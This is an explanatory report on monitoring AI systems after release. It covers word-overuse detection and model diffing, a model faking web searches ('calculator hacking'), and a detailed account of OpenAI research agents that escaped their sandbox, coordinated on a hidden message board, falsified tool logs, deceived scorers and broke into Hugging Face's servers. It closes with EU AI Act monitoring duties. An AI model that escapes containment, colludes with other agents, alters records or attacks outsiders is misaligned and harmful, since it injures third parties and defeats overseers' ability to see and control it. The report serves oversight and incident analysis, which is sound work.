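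The discovery that pointed to the cause came about four months after the launch of GPT-5.1. That is short compared with the years it took to expose the sepsis alarm's weaknesses, but a developer also has to compare the delay with the time between training runs. If a developer starts a new run every six weeks, two or three more runs will begin with the fault if finding the cause takes 17 weeks, but at most one will if it takes four. Filtering the data then helps only the runs that haven't started, and the rest need retraining or a patch.

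A developer could shorten the later stages of such an investigation by recording which model, system prompt and reward produced each training example. Engineers who discovered a bad reward could then find every training example it had influenced, including those with tics nobody had listed, and the training runs that had used those examples.

This delay can be explained without a conflict of interest. Flattery in the GPT-4o update raised the figures by which OpenAI judged its product, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to want its models to mention goblins. It also had little reason to investigate the habit urgently, because the habit did almost no harm. The same delay would matter much more if the habit were giving bad medical advice.

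### Finding a word nobody suspects

The November check included "goblin" only because one researcher had noticed it. A more systematic method is to count every word in the answers of two model versions and rank the words by how much their use has changed. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with a Llama model before and after it was trained to follow instructions, without choosing any words in advance. *Antislop* (2025) compared models with human writing instead, and also counted phrases of two or three words. In its most extreme example, one of Google's Gemma models used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often in stories as people do.

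Such a list would probably have included "goblin" if it covered enough text. Suppose the word appears in one answer in 10,000 and its use then rises by 175%. Testing this word alone at the 5% significance level takes about 96,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Testing 50,000 words at that level would produce about 2,500 false alarms, and correcting for this raises the number needed to about 400,000 answers per version. A developer with millions of users can easily collect that many, and nobody has to grade them. Someone still has to decide which changes matter, because a new product or film can also make a word more common.

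Word lists miss changes in tone or reasoning that use ordinary words. Researchers look for these with *model diffing* methods, which compare two models' behaviour and propose differences. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) have a language model read the answers. A second program breaks that model's internal activity into about 61,500 labelled features, such as "mentions of dogs", and the researchers look for features that are more common in one set of answers than in another. In two tests with known differences, the top features scored 0.75 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the right difference and 0.5 means a related one.

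This method, applied to five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, showed that newer models playing a character increasingly described objects as if they were people, which is fairly close to calling an oven a filthy little goblin. The method can also be used on training data. In the fine-tuning examples for Tulu 3, an open model, it linked the phrase "I hope it is correct" to certain maths problems. The finished model had learned the phrase and also used it in answers to some programming questions.

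Another approach is to have a language model describe the differences in words. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, give both models the same prompts, grouped by topic, and have a third model propose one difference per group. A fourth model then uses the proposed difference to try to identify which model wrote new, unlabelled answers. The researchers keep only the differences that pass this test after correcting for the number of tests.

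They tried this with 36 personalities they had given a model through hidden instructions. The accepted differences had an average AUROC (the accuracy measure used for the sepsis alarm) of 0.94 on new answers from the same group and 0.88 on other groups. The method recovered the hidden personality in every run, though on average from only 65% of the groups. Each proposal cost about $0.09. In another test, the researchers edited ten facts in a model, including one about the capital of Albania. The method found that the edited model drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics in unrelated answers, while a conventional yes-or-no test showed almost no change.

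*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches and found them about equally accurate. The feature method tended to find particular symbols and words, while the language-model method found broader behaviour. Both detected that the newer of two versions of a Gemini model used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

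Their results also show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. One proposed difference, that a model gave harmful advice, was right in all 17 cases where it applied, out of 500 test prompts. With so few cases, the true accuracy could easily be below 90%. Both methods also missed that researchers had trained another model to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers. Inspecting the model's internal activity might have revealed it, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that comparing models this way can make a feature look new when training has only rearranged it.

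Any method that uses a small sample can miss rare habits. Kempf and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 prompts. At the rates in the table above, that many answers would contain about 0.2 mentions of "goblin" outside the Nerdy setting and 16 within it. A developer would therefore have to run the comparison separately for each personality to have a realistic chance of finding the habit.

### Why dishonesty is harder to count

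A figure of speech is harder to count than a word like "goblin", which a computer can find without understanding the sentence around it. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) tested a detector for sentences that correct themselves in the form "not X, but Y". The detector was right about 82% of the passages it flagged in text written by models but only 17% in text written by people, who usually used the same words for an ordinary contrast. A simple count would greatly overstate how often people use the figure, and so understate how much models overuse it.

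A model's answer may show no sign of dishonesty. GPT-5.1, the model in which OpenAI first counted goblins, also had a habit OpenAI called "calculator hacking". The company explains, in a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model then used its browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched the web. This accounted for most of its deceptive behaviour in use. Such an answer can be correct and read normally, so a checker has to compare the model's claims with its tool call records.

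OpenAI says tests based on conversations with the older GPT-5 revealed this habit, which suggests that developers can find some such problems before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, reports that simulated use predicted the frequency of misbehaviour after release better than the previous model's rates did in 8 of 11 categories with large changes. But developers can measure how often a misbehaviour occurs only after someone has defined it.

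*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to search for problems that nobody has defined in advance. OpenAI's models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, ChatGPT had promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. The search is less suited to finding faults that users enjoy, such as flattery, because these may improve their mood. It also depends on how capable the judging model is, and OpenAI found that models from only a year earlier were not capable enough.

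A change in judgement can be even harder to establish, because there may be no tool record to check and reasonable people may disagree about each answer. If a chatbot starts to recommend slightly riskier investments, each recommendation could be defensible on its own. An automated judge's false alarms can also hide a real change, as they can in counts of users in crisis. If dishonest answers rose from 0.1% to 0.275% of all answers, the same 175% increase as in mentions of "goblin", a judge that is right 99% of the time would flag only 16% more answers.

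## OpenAI's autonomous agents in 2026: what was recorded and who noticed

An agent may work for hours or days through software tools, and every step can look reasonable even when the result is something nobody would have approved. This makes its work harder to check than a chatbot's answer, which is a single text. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model, built to work alone for very long periods, that the company tried out in limited internal use.

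In one internal test, the model had to improve on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat program, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to cut it off from the outside world, and then published its work. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

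OpenAI's existing tests had not covered such behaviour. The company paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a new kind of monitoring before it let staff use the model again.

### Ten steps that each look harmless

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions so far, called the *trajectory*, for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or the company.

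Suppose the online shop's refund report for June adds up to $12,400, but the bank paid out only $12,360. An employee asks an agent to resolve the difference without changing any refund records.

| Step | The agent's action | Judged alone | Judged with the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the refund report | Allowed | Part of the task |
| 2 | Opens the bank statement | Allowed | Part of the task |
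| 3 | Compares the two | Allowed | One $40 refund never reached the customer |
| 4 | Looks up that refund | Allowed | The shop still owes the money |
| 5 | Looks for a way to pay it | Allowed | Sensible, but the agent has no right to make payments |
| 6 | Reads the report's settings | Allowed | Has nothing to do with the payment |
| 7 | Copies the refund records to a test folder | Allowed, since the originals stay the same | Could be a precaution |
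| 8 | Deletes the $40 refund from the copy | Allowed, since this is test data | Removes the only unpaid refund |
| 9 | Makes the report use the copy | Allowed, since the agent may edit reports | Hides the debt |
| 10 | Tells the employee that the totals match | Allowed | True but misleading |

The agent has followed the wording of its instructions, but a customer is still owed $40. Checking each action separately would not reveal a problem. A trajectory monitor could pause the work at step 8 or 9 for the employee to review. It could not reliably identify a problem at step 7, because careful people also copy records before they try something.

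Long tasks give a monitor more chances to be wrong. If it mistakenly stops one step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it interrupts 1% of ten-step tasks but 63% of 1,000-step tasks. OpenAI lets users inspect and resume a paused session. The company deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since tried to reduce needless interruptions.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, but it published no counts. The cases it rated low severity include one in which the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

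On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that there had been no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The same day, it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company.

### From the first message to the break-in

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could fetch software from an internal package store, but they weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other.

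This timeline follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents in the package store, during training | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert. Staff found the message board but advised that the test need not stop |
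| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | A second alert. Staff found that agents had gained administrator rights, and rebuilt the store |
| 7 to 8 July | Reached the internet again and started new message boards | OpenAI had allowed cyber tests to resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced the attack |
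| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | A third alert, at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and found the connection |

The May events happened in training and the later ones in tests, so none of them came from customers' use. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

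The agents harmed outsiders. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at an unnamed storage service and an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company. None of these parties had agreed to take part in a test, and none could read OpenAI's logs. Monitoring that begins when a model is released would have started too late to protect them.

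### Who noticed, and when

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | OpenAI finds the connection, 20 July | 69 days |
| An OpenAI team sees the messages, about 26 May | Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | About 46 days |
| First security alert, 27 June | Break-in | 14 days |
| Break-in | Hugging Face cuts off access, 13 July | 2 days |
| Break-in | OpenAI finds the connection | 9 days |
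| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI finds the connection | 4 days |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The detection delay is hard to state as one number because people at OpenAI had seen the behaviour long before anyone treated it as a serious problem. On 27 June the responders correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym and found the message board. The agents had been assigned to hack something, so a network scan may have looked like part of the exercise. When the store failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or grasp what the messages meant. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. Teams in ordinary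 companies had described the same division to Leest and colleagues.

All three alerts concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reports no alert from the break-in at Hugging Face, and the alert of 19 July came from a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. If the agents had not attacked that infrastructure, the discovery might have taken much longer. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner, partly because the intruders were in its own servers. Similarly, the shop with the refund assistant notices its own losses sooner than its customers'.

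On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack as a worried customer, to ask whether its data was affected. Three days later, the two companies combined their records and connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store.

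The agents were aware of the attack, and many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents warning a human. They found between three and six agents that considered it and none that tried. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others that they had no way to reach anyone. A reporting channel might have helped a little with the second group.

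### What Hugging Face could see

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and recognised the work of an autonomous agent system, but couldn't tell from them which model was behind it. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI named its models as the source five days after the public announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

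Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. That is a reasonable reading of the actions. But the record of an intrusion can't show that hundreds of agents were working together because they believed a test was unwinnable, since only OpenAI had the agents' conversations with each other.

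### 1,200 separate traces

Wijk and Cotra of METR, an evaluation non-profit, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells.

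The board was emergent behaviour in a strong sense. One agent, stuck on a task it had concluded was impossible, left a request for help where other agents would find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They then handed out assignments, appointed owners for shared work and vetoed each other's plans. Many deliberately risked failing their own task so that others could learn something. Anyone who checked only such an agent's score would have seen an ordinary failed test.

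Splitting the results by task would have helped, because OpenAI could then have watched the agents on unsolved tasks first. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these 198 make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700)).

Each of these agents had its own trace, and nothing in the transcripts connected an agent that posted a message with one that read it and changed its plans. Wijk and colleagues had to build those links afterwards by matching important messages that agents wrote with those that others read. A shared trace format, such as OpenTelemetry's draft, would make it easier to combine logs from two companies, but it would not have supplied these links, because the agents were communicating through a channel that nobody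 knew to record.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a check against about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was around nine hours. Many transcripts were also missing parts because an agent's environment had restarted.

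To find out how much they were missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. This test is simple and useful because it checks the completeness of one record against another. An earlier selection of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, held only about 30% of the agents' activity. The later set came from a plain text search for the board's location, which was easy once people knew about the board.

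The two reports seem to conflict on whether agents falsified the records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts, but neither report explains this. All the cases found were small trials, mostly easy to spot, and the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. A log that an agent can alter is weaker evidence than one it can't reach, such as the records of the network it uses.

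### $400,000 for 1,300 transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them. This used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. Anthropic's Clio summarises a chat for about a twentieth of a cent. The investigators did more demanding work, reading their material many times and asking hard questions of it, but the difference in cost helps explain why nobody routinely studies long traces this closely.

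Ordinary monitoring would need fewer searches. The investigators searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, so each search cost at most about $26 per transcript on average. At that price, one search across 20,000 agents would cost about half a million dollars, though a developer pays less than the list price for its own model. It would be cheaper to first select agents by simple properties, such as unexpected contact with other systems, and read only their transcripts.

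The AI readers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis that often failed to highlight the most important findings. They did not catch it lying but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

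The investigators also depended on OpenAI in other ways. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May, and nearly all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Both sides agreed that the investigation would not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own inquiry. OpenAI's account of who noticed what, and when, therefore has no independent check. The company could also remove non-public information from the published text, though Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They took no payment, but they admit that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training,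 which could take weeks or months. A developer can refuse such an investigation unless a law requires it.

### Agents without names

Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the package store, so a login alone did not show which agent had acted. The agents invented names for themselves, often based on their tasks. These names confused the investigators, who thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent.

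The names confused the agents as well. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same author. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

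A developer could instead attach an identifier to all of an agent's outgoing requests, recording the organisation, the model and the run. Hugging Face could then have looked up whom to call on 11 July. But an agent that is already ignoring its limits may drop the identifier or send its requests through someone else's account, as these agents did. An identifier is more trustworthy if the developer's network adds it and the agent can't remove it, but this works only for traffic that takes the intended route. Separate credentials for each agent would at least have made OpenAI's internal records easier to read.

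### Written reasoning as evidence

The best evidence of why the agents acted as they did came from their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the test's automated scorer. They worked hard to falsify records of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access would have seen the reasoning too.

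OpenAI used this reasoning to look back through training. In one run that contributed to the prototype, unauthorised messages between agents stayed about equally common throughout, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, so a count of messages alone would not have shown the change. The agents that started the new message board on 8 July had also been trained while the old one existed. Rebuilding the store erased the messages, but the agents kept the habit of messaging each other, much as GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins after a reward was removed.

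Even when agents reason openly, their motives can be disputed. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and say that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. Some of the reasoning was too cryptic for them to understand. OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 passages word for word, so much of the rest appears in paraphrase.

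Models' reasoning may also become less reliable as developers rely on it more. One agent's reasoning raised the question of whether its thoughts were being logged. A model that learns they are could start to leave things out. OpenAI plans to add rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning. If any of these rewards penalise suspicious reasoning, training may teach models to write innocent-looking reasoning instead of behaving better. Scoring flattery and then training against the score carries the same risk. Comparing the reasoning with independent records of the model's actions would give some warning, because the reasoning would begin to differ from the records.

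### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating that went undetected. The company argues that its products are better protected. In its own preliminary tests, the standard instructions and harness that customers get made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, and a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results also mean that the least restrained agents were running where OpenAI monitored reasoning least, because it had concentrated that monitoring on internal programming work rather than research.

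By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype. It has since restricted network access, isolated high-risk code more strictly and extended the monitoring of reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also writing down who may decide to stop a run.

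OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its detection, and it has not said how many false alarms the monitor raises. The alert on 27 June did not lead to action, so OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the monitor. OpenAI now expects staff who are paged to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

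## How the EU AI Act divides the work of monitoring

OpenAI adopted its new 30-minute rule voluntarily and can drop it. The European Union's AI Act will require developers and deployers of certain AI systems to keep records, monitor how the systems behave in use, and report serious incidents to a public authority.

Most of these duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, which the Act defines mainly by their purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as credit scoring, exam scoring and software that sorts CVs. The online shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, so the shop would have none of these duties.

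Suppose a logistics firm buys a system that scores job applications, and its recruiters read only those with high scores. The software company that built the system is the developer ("provider" in the Act), the logistics firm is the deployer, and the recruiters are the users. Most of the harm from wrong scores falls on applicants, who never use the system.

Having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't exempt the firm from the rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The firm would also take on the developer's duties if it put its own name on someone else's high-risk system or used a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

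### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

Most of the Act's monitoring duties are in *Article 12*, *Article 26*, *Article 72* and *Article 73*, which the European Commission publishes online as separate pages. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the related Article 19.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
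| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, report risks and incidents |
| 72 | Developer | Follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime |
| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |

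The logs must help people recognise risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by both companies. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A developer might therefore log the time and score of each application but omit the system's version, so nobody could later tell whether an update had changed the scores.

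The logistics firm has to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the developer writes. If the instructions hardly mention monitoring, the firm may not have to do much of it. If the firm has reason to think the system poses a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must inform the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. An applicant can't learn from this notice how the system scored people with similar CVs, so she can't tell whether it treated her unfairly.

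A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads to certain kinds of harm. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, these include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants could count. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft guidance treats misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. A drop in accuracy would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the listed harms.

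The developer has to report a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten, and other serious incidents within 15. These periods start when the developer or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they never start if neither notices it. If the logistics firm discovers on 1 March that the system has discriminated against women, but doesn't tell the developer until 12 March, the developer may have only four days left to report it.

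After reporting, the developer must investigate without delay. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. Quick repairs can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July 2026, for example, it erased the messages that its agents had left there.

### Dates after the Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules, which had been due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment.

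| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce them |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

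The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that delays to technical standards and national supervisory bodies made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

It is not entirely clear whether the postponement covers monitoring plans and incident reports. The Omnibus delayed the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and contains Articles 12, 19 and 26, but Articles 72 and 73, which cover these plans and reports, are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which both articles apply to AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2028 for the rules on such products. The later date seems more workable, because developers can hardly monitor high-risk systems as the law requires before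 the rules defining those systems apply.

Many existing systems may stay outside the rules for longer. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a clause under which the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This clause gives a developer a reason to sell its screening system before December 2027 and to describe later updates as minor. In April 2026, a single line in a system prompt made Claude's code measurably worse, but few people would call that a significant design change.

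The Commission's guidance is also late. The Commission was due to explain incident reporting by August 2025, but published only a draft that September. The final version was still missing when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress after the Omnibus came out in July 2026. By then, only a few countries had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point. The template for monitoring plans is due only three months before employers and their suppliers have to comply. Certain deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

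### The developer must monitor, but the employer has the results

Article 72 requires the developer to analyse relevant data that "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. Neither this article nor Article 26 specifies which data the employer must give the developer in normal operation, how often, or in what form. The employer must warn the developer of a serious incident, but the developer would need routine data to notice a gradual decline.

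| Evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| Changes to the system | Developer |
| The score for each application | Employer, and also the developer if it hosts the service |
| Whom recruiters interviewed and hired | Employer |
| How well the new employees work | Employer |
| How well the rejected applicants would have worked | Nobody |

Suppose the software runs on its customers' own computers, and an update makes it mark down people with gaps in their careers. The share of them it recommends falls from 40% to 25%. The logistics firm receives 200 applications a month, 20 of them from people with such gaps. The formula used above for Claude's server faults, n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d², shows how many it needs to compare:

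16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.15² ≈ 170

To detect the fall reliably, the firm needs about 170 such applications from before the update and 170 from after it. Collecting each set takes eight and a half months, but the firm has to keep its logs for only six months. If 50 similar employers sent their figures to the developer, it would receive 1,000 such applications a month and could detect the fall in about five days.

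A developer that hosts the service would see the fall, but it would need the interview results to judge whether the new scores were worse. Those results cover only applicants who were interviewed. The employer could fill part of this gap by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants, much as one financial firm described earlier ignores its model's predictions for a small share of its traffic.

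Discrimination by ethnic origin or disability is especially hard to check for, because employers often don't record these characteristics and data-protection law restricts their use. The Omnibus allows deployers to process such data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it does not require them to look for it.

### What a contract could add

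The employer and the developer could settle many of these questions when they agree the sale.

| Contract term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The employer sends monthly counts of scores, interviews and hires for each version of the system | The developer can't see the outcomes |
| The developer announces updates and attaches a version number to every score | The employer can't link a change in scores to an update |
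| Both keep matching records for two years under shared case numbers, as far as data-protection law allows | Six months may be too short to establish a baseline |
| The employer can export its logs, including when the contract ends | The developer may delete logs held on its own servers |
| Each side reports a suspected serious incident to the other within 24 hours | The legal deadline may already be running |
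| An outside auditor may examine both sets of records | Neither company can check the other's account |

The term on monthly counts is probably the most useful, because it lets the developer compare employers without receiving any CVs. If scores fall at only one employer, the cause may be a local setting or a change in who applies, but if they fall everywhere on the day of an update, the update is probably the cause.

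A small employer usually has to accept the developer's standard contract, so the outcome depends largely on whether the developer wants the data. The developer could also put some of these requirements in the instructions for use, which the employer must follow by law. But a developer that wants to sell its product easily may prefer short instructions.

### Who gains from paying?

Suppose that monitoring the screening system properly costs €100,000 a year and prevents €400,000 of expected harm. The developer would bear 20% of this harm through lost business, the deployer another 20% through poor hiring, and the users, here the job applicants, the remaining 60%. A company that paid for monitoring alone would spend €100,000 to avoid a loss of €80,000, so neither company gains by doing so, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost by €300,000.

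The table gives each party's gain or loss compared with no monitoring.

| Arrangement | Developer | Deployer | Applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays alone, by choice or because the law requires it | −€20,000 | +€80,000 | +€240,000 | +€300,000 |
| Companies share the cost equally | +€30,000 | +€30,000 | +€240,000 | +€300,000 |
| Deployer owes applicants a quarter of their losses, and pays for monitoring to avoid this | +€80,000 | +€40,000 | +€180,000 | +€300,000 |
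| Companies can report faults without punishment, but nothing else changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Sharing the cost* benefits both companies, so they could agree to it without any law. But this works only if together they bear more than a quarter of the harm, since monitoring costs a quarter of what it saves. If applicants bore 80%, the companies would jointly spend €100,000 to save themselves €80,000. Applicants could well bear that much of the harm in recruitment, because a qualified person who doesn't get an interview loses a job, while the employer may hire someone nearly as good. A developer with hundreds of customers would also have to negotiate with each of them, and every customer would prefer the others to pay.

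*Liability* can work even if applicants recover only a small share of their losses. The deployer already stands to lose €80,000, so an extra €20,000 in expected compensation, one twelfth of the applicants' losses, would let it break even on monitoring. But an applicant can sue only if she finds out the system treated her unfairly, and the evidence is in records she can't see. If successful claims are likely only after monitoring has uncovered a fault, liability gives the deployer a reason not to monitor.

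A *legal duty* doesn't depend on applicants discovering anything. Since the developer loses €20,000 by complying, the expected fine for not complying must exceed that. If the authorities inspect one developer in 20 each year and always detect a breach, the fine must be more than €400,000. Inspectors also have to recognise real monitoring. If a €10,000 document satisfies them, the developer will buy the document rather than lose €20,000 by monitoring.

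*Protected reporting* means that a company or an employee who promptly reports a fault does not suffer for it. This protection doesn't make monitoring profitable by itself, as the last row shows, but it becomes important when the law punishes companies for faults they know about.

### When it pays not to know

Suppose the companies have agreed to share the cost, so each expects to gain €30,000 from monitoring. Lawmakers then introduce a €200,000 penalty for a company that knew about a serious fault, and monitoring has a 25% chance of revealing one. The expected penalty is €50,000, which turns the gain into a loss of €20,000. A company that does not monitor avoids the penalty because nobody can show that it knew about a fault.

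| Penalty | Gain or loss from monitoring |
|---|---|
| None | +€30,000 |
| €200,000 for known faults | −€20,000 |
| €40,000 for faults the company reports itself | +€20,000 |
| €40,000 for faults it reports itself, €200,000 for faults it should have found | +€45,000 |

The last row assumes that the authorities would learn of half of the faults anyway, for example from complaints. A company that doesn't monitor faces an expected penalty of €25,000 (25% × 50% × €200,000), compared with €10,000 for one that does. Lawmakers can therefore keep strong penalties if they also punish companies for failing to monitor and reduce the penalty for those that report a fault themselves.

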